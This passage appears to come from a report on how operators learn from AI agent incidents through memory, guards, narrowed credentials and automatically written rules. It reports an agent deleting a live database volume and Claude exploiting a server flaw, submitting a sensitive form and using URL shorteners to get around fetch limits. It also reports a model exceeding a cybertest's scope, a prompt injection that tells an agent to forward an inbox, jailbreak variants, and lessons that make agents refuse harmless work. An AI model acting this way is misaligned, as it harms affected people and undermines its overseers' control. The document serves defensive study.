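| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
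| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Agents with stored lessons sometimes did worse than agents with no memory. Llama 4 Scout completed 7.2% of the ALFWorld tasks with ExpeL's rules and 29.3% with no memory. ExpeL also did worse than no memory in two other settings, and storing trajectories and abstractions together did worse in one.

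These were exceptions, however. Abstractions alone beat no memory in all nine settings, though only slightly in some, so the paper's title overstates the case against them. Plain trajectories beat abstractions in seven of the nine, which is the stronger result.

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven settings and averaged 59.9%, against 53.5% for trajectories and 49.0% for abstractions. Reflexion narrowly beat it with Gemma on ALFWorld, where nearly every method scored close to the maximum. Storing both kinds of memory beat it by 2.2 points with Gemma on ScienceWorld, but Anti-Persistence's results there varied by more than that between repetitions.

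Anti-Persistence differs from the other methods in several ways, including how it chooses a mode, so a narrower experiment isolated the effect of discarding the guidance. Agents generated guidance the same way in both versions, but in one the harness kept it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28 points. When Llama 4 Scout kept its guidance on ALFWorld, its success rate was 26.7%, lower than without memory.

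Wang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-Coder-Next prepared lessons for 30 AppWorld tasks. It completed 23% of the tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. The gap between no lessons and wrong ones is about one task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that correct lessons help than that wrong ones hurt. But it is hard to guarantee that a lesson is good. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 screen each new lesson raised the success rate of the abstraction memory from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

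### Keeping the lesson and its evidence together

Discarding every lesson seems excessive when people have carefully investigated the incident. Models generated the lessons in Wang's study, and nobody checked most of them. Wang and colleagues note that their design gives up the benefit of reusing reliable knowledge.

Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called WikiTrace, which keeps each lesson but links it to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. In one example, an ExpeL rule stated that a household task was complete once an object was next to a lit lamp. The run behind the rule contradicted it, but an agent with only the rule had no way to find out.

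WikiTrace averaged 90.2% on the eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0% for the same lessons without their sources and 79.5% with no memory. Even without sources, the lessons did well, which seems to conflict with Wang's results. This may be because Lee and colleagues built the memory once, from runs in which the agent had no memory, so a wrong lesson could not affect the runs that produced later lessons. The studies also used different models and ways of writing lessons, so this explanation is a guess.

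They also measured how often the agent failed with memory on tasks it could usually do without it. The failure rate was 4.5% with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the unlinked lessons. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a rate of 9.7%, so many failures that look like the fault of memory are ordinary variation. In a separate sample of 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts, a model acting as judge traced 52% to a memory entry the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the entry was wrong.

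An entry can include some of its evidence. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, has a model write lessons with five parts: a title, the guidance, the evidence for it, the situation that should trigger the lesson, and a confidence level. The instructions forbid the model to claim that one episode proves the lesson will work in future. For an incident, the evidence could be a link to the review and the results of the replays.

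### When the entry is out of date

A lesson can be correct when written and wrong a month later. Just after the PocketOS deletion, it would have been accurate to record that deletions through Railway's API were permanent. Railway's 48-hour recovery period now covers them, so an agent relying on that entry would be more careful than necessary, which is fairly harmless. It would be far more dangerous for an agent to rely on a 48-hour recovery period that a hosting company had since withdrawn.

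*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes. It used 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it outright. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The model then had to respond to a direct question about whether the user still cycles, a request that wrongly assumed they do, and an open request for a commuting plan.

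Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2% overall. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as the user's home city, the model identified the change 92% of the time if asked directly. If the request assumed the old fact was still true, the model challenged that assumption only 30% of the time. Operators can expect the same problem when a task description contains an outdated assumption that an old memory entry seems to confirm.

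Better search doesn't stop an agent from relying on outdated facts. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the study, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that asked about the old fact or assumed it. But when a request assumed the old fact, LightMem failed 99% of the time even after retrieving the new information. It had stored both versions and marked very few of the old ones for updating.

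Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that decides as soon as new information arrives whether each related entry is still valid. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions, and the prototype still succeeded on less than half of open requests. Models released since the May 2026 study may do better, but the results are a good reason to check old entries when the system they describe changes.

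An entry can also help the agent discover that the entry is out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports on agents whose experience came from an earlier version of a system. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded at the new one 46% of the time. Agents given a hand-written history of the earlier task succeeded 88% of the time when the history ended with a step that read back the stored result, and 58% when it left out this check. The agents copied the procedure in the history, so 84% of them read back their own result after seeing the check, compared with 30% after doing the earlier task themselves. A lesson about deleting volumes could likewise end with an instruction to confirm what the deletion would affect.

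### Side effects

Agents tend to treat a remembered solution as the answer to the current task. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents with five memory systems on 76 tasks that the agents had solved in all three runs without memory, and found 115 failures in which a memory entry visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. Sometimes it kept applying the old solution even when evidence in the current task contradicted the memory.

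Lessons from failures can also make an agent give up too soon. Zhao and Zhang's team found one that instructed customer-service agents to stop troubleshooting and escalate after three unsuccessful explanations, even if repairs were still available. Similarly, a lesson such as "never delete storage", drawn from a deletion incident, could prevent an agent from removing temporary volumes when its user asks it to.

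Retrieved entries take up space in the context, and MERIT used about twice as many tokens as the same repair process without memory. If an agent can write to its own memory while it reads web pages or emails, an outsider can plant a false lesson for later sessions to follow.

Some of these errors come from storing a fixed answer where the agent needed to check. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three runs in which Claude Opus 5 played a puzzle game with mirrored controls. In each run, the agent learned which direction worked on the fourth level and used it on the fifth, where the game had reversed it. In two runs, the agent then rewrote its script so that it had to supply the direction each time. In the third, it only replaced the old value with the new one. When the direction reversed again on the sixth level, the agent tried both values and recovered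 within a few moves in the first two runs, but failed again in the third.

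## When can code block the failure whatever the model decides?

Code can block a failure when it runs outside the model, receives the action before the action takes effect, and can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. A harness can meet the first two conditions for any tool call that passes through it, but guards fail mostly by misclassifying harmful actions as harmless, or the reverse.

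### A simple guard

A guard runs after the model requests an action and before the harness carries it out. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, it could look like this:

```
for each tool call the model requests:
    if the tool is "delete_volume":
        environment = look up which environment uses this volume
        if environment is not "staging":
            do not run the call
            tell the agent: "Blocked. Stop and ask a person."
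            go on to the agent's next request
    run the call
    add the result to the agent's context
```

The guard doesn't depend on what the model decides, so it works even if the model lost the rule against deleting live volumes or gave more weight to a message about waiting customers. It blocks the call unless the lookup returns "staging", so it also blocks the call when the lookup fails, which engineers call failing closed.

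In Claude Code, an operator would put this code in a hook that runs before each tool call. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository has such a hook, which inspects every shell command from three agent tools and blocks destructive ones.

The guard above might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. It looks for a tool called "delete_volume", but PocketOS's agent sent its deletion to Railway as a web request. If the request went through a general tool for running commands, the guard would have found no match and let it pass. The operator could instead allow only calls on an approved list, which would block the web request but also any harmless command missing from the list.

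### Six options, from weakest to strongest

An operator who wants to stop the deletion has roughly six options:

- Ask a person to approve it. This works if the person reads the request and understands what it will do.
- Have a second model judge it. The model can interpret intent and unusual wording, but it can also be wrong. In Xiao, Sun and Chen's *AIR* (2026), the rules that an agent writes after an incident work this way.
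- Match a fixed pattern, such as the name of a deletion command. The result is the same every time, but the pattern covers only what its author foresaw.
- Check the resulting state. The harness makes the change in a copy, or in a form it can undo, and inspects the outcome before making it final. It doesn't matter which command produced the change.
- Narrow the permission, so that the agent's credential works in staging and nowhere else.
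- Remove the tool or credential altogether.

The order reflects how much has to go right each time the agent acts. It is only a rough guide, since a careful person who gets one clear question a week will do better than a badly written pattern.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays include a small example of a state check. His agents kept forgetting to update the number of skills listed in his documentation, so he added a check that compares the counts before git accepts a change. The failure recurred on Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the check, which stopped it in all three runs where it was used.

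### AgentSpec: stopping the actions someone has described

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing guards. Each rule has a trigger, the event that activates it; a set of predicates, yes-or-no tests that must all be true for the rule to apply; and an enforcement, the action the harness then takes. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the predicate is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user.

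The harness can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or have the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination leaves the decision to the model, so it is closer to a timed reminder than to a block.

The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. The paper reports a rate above 90%, which fits the data if one excludes two categories (leaving 333 of 364) in which the agent hadn't written the flaw it was asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. All 58 came from four categories in which every alarm was false. An operator could find such faulty rules by testing them on a few near-negative cases.

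A second test, with a simulated household robot, included harmless tasks, so it gives a better idea of how much the rules interfere with safe work. The robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its success on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules, though some of that drop may be chance.

One rule prevented 96 of the hazardous tasks by itself. It stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. Because the rule doesn't depend on a list of known accidents, it covers laptops, toasters and things nobody mentioned. But it also stops the robot from watering a plant that someone forgot to list.

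Speed was no obstacle. Testing the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted between 10 and 25 seconds.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they then tested, so the results overstate how well the rules would handle new dangers. However, an operator is in a similar position after an incident, because they already know which failure they need to block.

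### Progent: blocking whatever the task doesn't need

AgentSpec lets an action through unless a rule catches it, whereas in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) the harness blocks every tool call that no rule allows. The rules apply to a tool's arguments as well as its name, so a rule can, for example, allow Slack messages only to Alice.

Their main example is an agent that has to summarise a user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent follows the instruction and tries to forward the inbox, but no rule allows it to send email. The harness returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

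Writing such a list by hand for every task would be impractical, so a model drafts it from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. That could let an attacker's text influence the guard itself. To prevent this, Progent treats tighter and looser rules differently. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a policy P allows, the harness applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

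A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval unless the new policy blocks everything the old one blocked. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies to check this.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both cases, the agent completed about as much of its real work as before. These tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 was less vulnerable even without Progent, and its rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

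In the tests, every request to loosen the rules was approved, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step contributed little to the low rates. Most of the benefit came from the first list, which the model drafted before the agent had read anything an attacker could have written. That list alone brought the rate on AgentDojo down to 2.5%.

Two of the comparisons are relevant to the order of the six options. Three detectors, models trained to recognise planted instructions, produced many false alarms and misses on AgentDojo. Another defence had a model pick the tools a task needed and removed the rest. It lost more useful work than Progent and stopped fewer attacks, because it could only remove a tool or leave it unrestricted. Removing a tool is the strongest option only if it is the right one to remove and the agent can do without it.

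*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of Progent, objects that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. Any guard has this limitation. The solver can prove that a new policy is no looser than the old one, but it can't prove that the old one was correct.

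All of these tests involved attackers, whereas PocketOS lost its data to the agent's own mistake. The same default ought to help there too, because nobody had asked for a deletion, so a list drawn up from the task shouldn't have allowed one. Progent's standard error message would need changing, though. It tells the agent to continue with other tools or arguments, which makes sense when an attacker wanted the action, but an agent that has decided to delete a volume should be told to stop.

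### ContextCov: turning a rule file into checks

Many operators already have the raw material for guards, because their rule files are full of prohibitions. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, converts these files into code automatically. A program splits the file into single rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project. Models then write a check for each rule:

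- For a rule about commands, the harness places a small script in front of the real program. If the agent calls a forbidden command, the script refuses and quotes the rule.
- For a rule about how code should look, the check searches the structure of the finished code.
- For a rule about which parts of a project may depend on which, the check maps the project's imports and looks for forbidden links.
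- For a rule that takes judgement, a model reviews the change. It can only issue a warning, because it may be wrong.

Sharma had GPT-5.2 work on 300 bugs from 12 open-source projects, always with a rule file in the context. With the file alone, 67.0% of the final solutions had no violations. When the agent also got feedback from the checks, with up to five rounds of corrections, 88.3% had none. Violations of the rules on commands and project structure disappeared, and all the remaining violations concerned the code itself.

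The agent also fixed slightly more bugs with the checks, 172 compared with 159 (p = 0.031), but runs took longer, at 422 seconds on average instead of 328. But in pylint, the project with the longest rule file and the most checks, the agent fixed none of the six bugs with the checks, compared with three without them. Six bugs are too few to conclude much from, but I would expect overly strict checks to cause problems first in a project with that many.

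In a third version, a second model reviewed each solution against the rule file and commented in ordinary language. Only 50.3% of those solutions had no violations, a smaller share than with no review.

These figures favour ContextCov somewhat, because the same checks both gave the agent feedback and measured its compliance. The checks are also sometimes wrong: people who reviewed 384 of the violations found in existing code agreed with 83% of them. A solution that passes the checks therefore does not necessarily follow the rules.

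Sharma chose to interpret unclear rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", which names one tool for installing packages, the harness blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a false alarm is the better error, because it prompts someone to write the rule more precisely. That is reasonable when a developer is around to notice, but an agent running overnight may lose a night's work to a false alarm.

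Anyone who reads code can see what a check tests, so a developer can spot misunderstandings and edit the checks before using them. This isn't possible with an instruction like "keep the architecture clean", because nobody can inspect how a model will interpret it.

### What a guard can't check

A guard can test only what the harness gives it. A pattern that matches one deletion command misses the same deletion inside a script, and it also blocks the agent from writing that command in a manual. A broader pattern misses fewer deletions but causes more false alarms. A blocked agent may also reach the same result by another route, because the guard blocks one action without changing the agent's goal.

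Some actions never pass through the guard. An operator can install Progent as a separate program between the agent and its outside tools without changing the agent's code, but tools built into the agent then bypass it. Adding Progent to the agent's own code covers the built-in tools too, but takes more work. Neither version checks what the agent writes to its user, so bad advice gets through. Before relying on a guard, an operator should list every way the agent can change something and confirm in a replay that each one passes through the guard.

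The hardest cases are those in which the harmful call is identical to a legitimate one. Deleting a volume may be correct when its owner has asked for it and disastrous a day later, and no pattern in the command distinguishes the two. The guard at the start of this section works only because a record outside the model links each volume to an environment, so the guard will be wrong if that record is wrong.

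### Asking a person

A person can know things that no record contains, such as whether the owner wanted the volume deleted. But people get used to approving requests. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to a March 2026 figure from Anthropic that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites.

Careful and careless users could both produce a 93% approval rate. If 93% of the requests were harmless and users refused exactly the other 7%, they would have a perfect record. If they refused 7% at random, they would approve about 93 of every 100 harmful requests. To see which is closer to what users do, an operator could mix a few harmful requests into a test environment and count how many of them users refuse.

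Even so, a person who has approved the last 50 requests has little reason to study the next one. Asking less often should help. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval, because the rest tightened them. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first list and every later change that loosened the rules. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients, so the result may not hold for a typical user.

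The wording of the question also matters, because a person is more likely to object to "Delete the volume used by the live site, together with its backups?" than to "Allow a request to Railway?" Having them type the volume's name makes it harder to approve by habit.

### Narrowing the credential

A narrower credential lets the system that holds the data block the request. Railway's servers check the token on every request, whichever model wrote it and whether it was sent by a dedicated tool, by a script or directly over the web, so nobody has to predict the command. If PocketOS's agent had been able to find only a token limited to staging, the live volume would have survived any variant of the deletion it tried.

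Whether code can block the failure depends partly on what controls the service offers. Railway's ordinary tokens apparently couldn't limit which operations an agent performed. It also depends on the agent having no access to other credentials. For tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* recommends keeping API keys outside the agent's environment so that the agent can't find them.

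A narrow token also blocks legitimate work that needs wider access. An agent with a staging token can't repair the live site at night or clear out its old volumes. A person has to do those jobs or issue a temporary token for them. If that happens every day, people will be tempted to hand over the broad token permanently. Where a service allows it, limiting what a token can do, as well as where it can be used, lets the agent do more of the useful work. The agent could have permission to restart the live site but not to delete its storage.

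### Removing the capability

Anthropic took the strongest option in October 2026, when it cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
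- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

In two of the four cases, Claude got around an existing restriction, which is a good reason not to add another of the same kind. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead cut live web access for internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026), this applies to all evaluations until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

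The UK AI Security Institute had made a similar change. It stopped enabling internet access by default in its tests of hacking ability, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Telling the model that the target was real hadn't helped, but an attack can't reach the target without a connection.

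An evaluation without internet access can't show how an agent behaves on the live web, where many customers will use it. Anthropic's recommendations for hacking tests therefore allow exceptions. When a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the outside evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Containment then depends on a guard again, and the guard is limited by what it can observe. The October decision also covers only evaluations, although Claude took some of the unintended actions while Anthropic staff were using it for work.

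## How broad should a rule drawn from one incident be, and can a model write it?

A rule should cover the kind of harm the incident caused, but not harmless work that resembles it. A model can draft such a rule in a minute or two. Someone still has to test the draft on harmful and harmless cases, because the incident alone can't show how broad the rule should be.

### One incident fits many rules

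Suppose an agent deletes the storage volume behind a live website. A rule against sending that exact request would have prevented this, as would a rule against deleting anything, or many rules in between. Replaying the incident doesn't show which rule to choose, because the agent passes the replay with any of them.

The rules differ only on other cases. As an illustration, take 20 invented harmful cases:

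- 1 exact repeat of the request;
- 11 deletions of other live volumes, databases or backups;
- 3 deletions of live customer files;
- 5 cases where the agent destroys live data without deleting anything, such as by overwriting it with test data.

The 20 near-negative cases, also invented, are 8 deletions of staging volumes, 7 deletions of temporary files, 2 deletions of old live volumes at their owner's request, and 3 restarts of the live database.

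| Rule | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: block this exact request | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Middle: block deletion of any volume, database or backup outside staging | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Broad: block every deletion | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The best choice depends on how common the harmful cases are and what each kind of error costs. Let q be the share of such tasks that are harmful, m the share of harmful cases that a rule misses, and f the share of harmless cases that it blocks. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, then

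average cost per task = q × m × M + (1 − q) × f × F

If one task in a thousand is harmful, the middle rule is better than the narrow one once a miss is more than about 180 times as bad as a false alarm. The broad rule, a ban on all deletions, is better than the middle one only above about 5,000 times. Losing a company's database could easily be that bad, but the ban still misses the five cases where the agent overwrites data. Extending the middle rule to overwriting would catch 17 of the 20 harmful cases, more than the ban does, and would still block only 2 harmless ones. It usually makes more sense to widen a rule to cover other ways of causing the same harm than to cover every use of the same command.

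*AutoSpec* (2026) automatically revises agents' safety rules, broadening a rule that misses a harmful run and tightening one that raises a false alarm. An incident is always a miss, so a team that learns only from incidents will keep broadening its rules. The team also needs near-negative cases, which are harmless runs that resemble the incident, to see where a rule is too broad.

Other methods restrict the edits a model can make. *VEPA* (2026) instructs a model to check which correct decisions depend on the existing rule, then make the smallest change that corrects the error. The model can split an overly broad rule into several narrower ones, but it must not use event identifiers as conditions. A rule with such a condition could pass a replay of the original event without preventing any other failure. *RIMRULE* (2026) has a model draft rules from many failed runs, then prunes them together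 into a compact set, because adding rules one at a time makes the result depend on the order in which the failures happened.

### AIR: an agent that writes its own rule

Xiao and colleagues presented AIR (Agent Incident Response) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. AIR uses two sets of rules, both written in ordinary language. In the main experiments, people wrote the first set in advance to describe incidents and how to respond to them. The agent writes the second set after incidents to prevent repeats.

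In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a report on a computer's configuration. The agent copies a system file that lists the user accounts into an unprotected folder. AIR then goes through four stages:

1. Detection: after each tool call, the harness selects the incident rules for that tool. The agent inspects its surroundings and judges whether an incident has occurred. Here, it finds a sensitive file in an unprotected folder.
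2. Containment: the agent follows the rule's instructions for stopping the harm, and deletes the copy.
3. Recovery: it confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed, and then abandons the original task.
4. Eradication: it writes a new rule based on its plan, the tool call and the result. This one blocks any plan that "suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders."

From then on, the agent checks each new plan against that rule, and the harness blocks the action if the plan matches. The rule is reasonably broad, since it covers other system files and still lets the agent copy ordinary project files. But it would miss an access token left in a project folder.

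Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three types of agent. The table adds up their results across all categories of risk.

| Measure | Coding agent | Simulated household robot | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Tasks that led to an incident | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Incidents detected | 542 | 143 | 44 |
| Incidents contained and reversed | 122 (all in reversible categories) | 134 | 43 |
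| Incidents whose repeat a new rule prevented | 535 | 138 | 43 |
| Average time to write a rule | 49 seconds | 94 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Running time on safe tasks | not reported | 1.44 times as long | 1.40 times as long |

These rates are high, but one entry looks wrong. In one category of coding errors, the paper reports 25 prevented repeats but 19 detected incidents, even though AIR writes a rule only after detecting an incident.

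AIR checks for an incident after the tool call, so it can't prevent the first incident. Xiao and colleagues didn't count reversals in 18 of the 25 coding categories, which include deleting files and posting them online, because the harm was irreversible. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, only the fourth stage would have helped, by guarding against a repeat.

The extra running time comes from checking harmless steps. For instance, watering a plant makes the robot check for liquid on electrical appliances. Xiao and colleagues suggest using a lightweight pattern match to decide which steps need the full check, or running a smaller model alongside the agent.

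### Do AIR's rules prevent repeats?

An experiment in the paper's appendix tests recurrence more directly. Each agent ran a random sample of risky tasks three times and could add or refine rules after each incident. The coding agent and the robot had 100 tasks each, and the computer-use agent had 50. The coding agent caused 54 incidents in the first round, 6 in the second and none in the third. The robot's count fell from 67 to 5 to 2, and the computer-use agent's from 8 to 1 to 0.

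The coding agent needed nine rules to get there, the robot 11 and the computer-use agent six. The first two averaged about six first-round incidents per rule, so their rules were broader than the individual incidents behind them. But each round used the same tasks, so the experiment is mainly a replay. It also didn't count how many harmless plans the rules blocked, which matters because a rule that blocked every plan would also have brought incidents to zero.

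AIR flagged none of the safe tasks in the main tests as incidents. This is useful evidence for the robot, because its safe tasks closely resembled the risky ones (putting a potato rather than a fork in a microwave, for example) and it completed 45 of the 50. Even so, no false alarms in 50 tasks is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

The result for the computer-use agent is much weaker evidence. The agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks because it couldn't cope with the web pages, so it may often have stopped before reaching a step that could trigger a false alarm. For both agents, the researchers counted safe tasks wrongly flagged as incidents. This count mostly tests the rules people wrote in advance, so it provides little evidence about whether the agents' own rules block harmless plans.

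The incidents also differed from most real ones. The benchmarks gave agents risky instructions, such as to open a phishing email and follow its directions, so the danger was often visible in the plan. PocketOS's agent was given no risky instruction, and a rule that judges plans could easily allow one that looks harmless, such as "remove the unused staging volume". People judged whether each incident had happened and whether the response had worked, so the scoring may have been generous.

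### Too narrow and too vague

People wrote the incident rules in the main tests, but Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write them. They gave it three example rules, a description of the agent and its tools, and examples of the risky tasks, then used its rules without correction. The agents detected 85% of coding incidents with GPT-5's rules and 96% with the human-written ones. For the robot, detection was 96% with GPT-5's rules and 100% with the human-written ones, and for the computer-use agent it was 89% and 94%.

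Some of the model's rules were too narrow. For example, "put metal fork in microwave" doesn't cover a metal spoon or a sheet of foil. Others were too vague, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which doesn't identify any particular action and can cause a false alarm when the agent heats a potato. A better rule would name the property that makes the fork dangerous, such as "a metal object is inside the microwave when it starts." Some rules also required impossible remedies, such as restoring a file that the agent had permanently deleted. The researchers conclude that people need to check and correct rules written by a model.

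More varied incidents needed more rules. One human-written rule was enough for each category of coding risk, because the tasks within a category were much alike. The robot's categories needed two to five rules each. This supports writing one rule for each way of causing harm and adding another when a different way appears, rather than broadening the first rule to cover both.

### Generating variants from one example

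An operator with a single incident can invent similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran an early test of this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers that a model would normally refuse to give. They used six types of jailbreak and gave each defence as few as one successful example per type. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants of each type by applying the same trick to other harmful requests.

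They compared five defences:

- text patterns that a model wrote and refined to match the attacks;
- a guard model retrained on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts;
- a simple classifier trained on embeddings of the prompts;
- the five most similar known attacks, added to the guard model's context as examples;
- extra text, added to each user's prompt to neutralise attacks.

The researchers tested each defence on new attacks of the same types, on altered versions it had not seen, and on harmless questions from real users. One altered version used Morse code where the original had used other codes. These tests correspond to recurrence, similar cases and side effects.

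With one example per type, the retrained guard cut the success rate of the original attack types by a factor of more than 240, and that of the altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The text patterns cut the success rate of the original types by a factor of more than 15, but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the guard did. Adding all the variants to the guard's training data lowered the success rate across both kinds of attack to about 1.3%, from about 12% with the single examples alone.

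All five defences refused more harmless questions than before, and the retrained guard had the smallest increase. Its training included harmless prompts from the same collection as the test questions, so the comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is.

Peng and colleagues caution that responding quickly may not be enough if a single harmful output can do serious damage. Deleting a database does that kind of damage, so writing rules quickly is a poor substitute for narrow permissions. Jailbreaks also differ from agent accidents because a jailbreak involves someone trying to get past the guard.

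*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a two-step response to new attacks. A text pattern provides immediate protection, and a detector trained on generated variants of the attack follows. After an incident, an operator could similarly block the exact command within minutes and later replace that rule with a broader, tested one.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that the security company Sangfor uses in its guardrail product. After staff confirm a new threat, models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains a small guard model. When the threat is a new harmful topic, the harmless examples are all about that topic. For gambling, they include requests for content that discourages it. Without such examples, the guard could learn to block the whole topic.

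The old guard caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless ones. The retrained guard caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. On role-play attacks, the old guard already caught 97% of the harmful requests but blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Retraining lowered that 67% to 1.7% without missing more attacks, so a fix can mostly involve narrowing what a guard blocks.

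Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language that the generating models handled badly. The team reporting these results includes Sangfor employees. The guard screens messages, not agents' actions, and the system starts with at least 30 examples of each threat, which an operator with one incident doesn't have. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each update partly to make it hard for attackers to feed the system false examples.

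The same tests showed a weakness in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an earlier guard that updates itself when prompts look unusual. It did well on jailbreaks with odd wording but hardly improved on political misinformation, because those prompts looked ordinary and never triggered an update. An agent's mistake can look ordinary too, which is another reason to start from a reviewed incident.

### Which part of the harness to change, if any

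Even a well-judged rule may be the wrong fix if the fault lies elsewhere. If an agent keeps quoting an outdated policy, the operator could replace the stored document, change how the agent searches for it, or add an instruction to check the date. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose between such edits for a customer-service agent at a simulated telecoms company.

DAAF chooses from five prepared edits: a different support procedure, a revised policy document, two changes to the agent's instructions, and a setting that stops the agent from making several tool calls at once. For each run, it recommends no change if there is little sign that the run failed, and an edit if it expects that edit to help. If the run seems to have failed but no edit has enough support, it leaves the case unresolved.

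To learn what the edits do, the researchers applied them one after another, in different orders, and reran the tasks after each addition. If R(S) is the success rate with a set of edits S in place, then

effect of edit c = average of [R(S with c added) − R(S)]

where the average covers the different sets that came before c. This took 5,280 runs on 220 tasks. After that, DAAF could estimate the effects for a new failure without any further runs.

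The researchers then tested DAAF on 114 new tasks. The unchanged agent had failed 83 of them and completed 31. The table compares DAAF with a language model that read the full record of each run and chose an edit itself.

| Method | Failed tasks repaired | Successful tasks broken | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no change | 12% | not reported | 29% |
| Language model chooses | 36% | 19% | 48% |
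| DAAF chooses | 63% | 3% | 72% |

Given a complete record of each failure, the language model named an edit that worked for 41% of them, hardly better than the 37% expected from choosing at random. Reading the record evidently gives a model little help in choosing a fix. DAAF did better because it was trained on what the edits actually did. Without that training, but with its failure detector still in place, the system repaired only 4% of the failed tasks and broke 25% of the successful ones.

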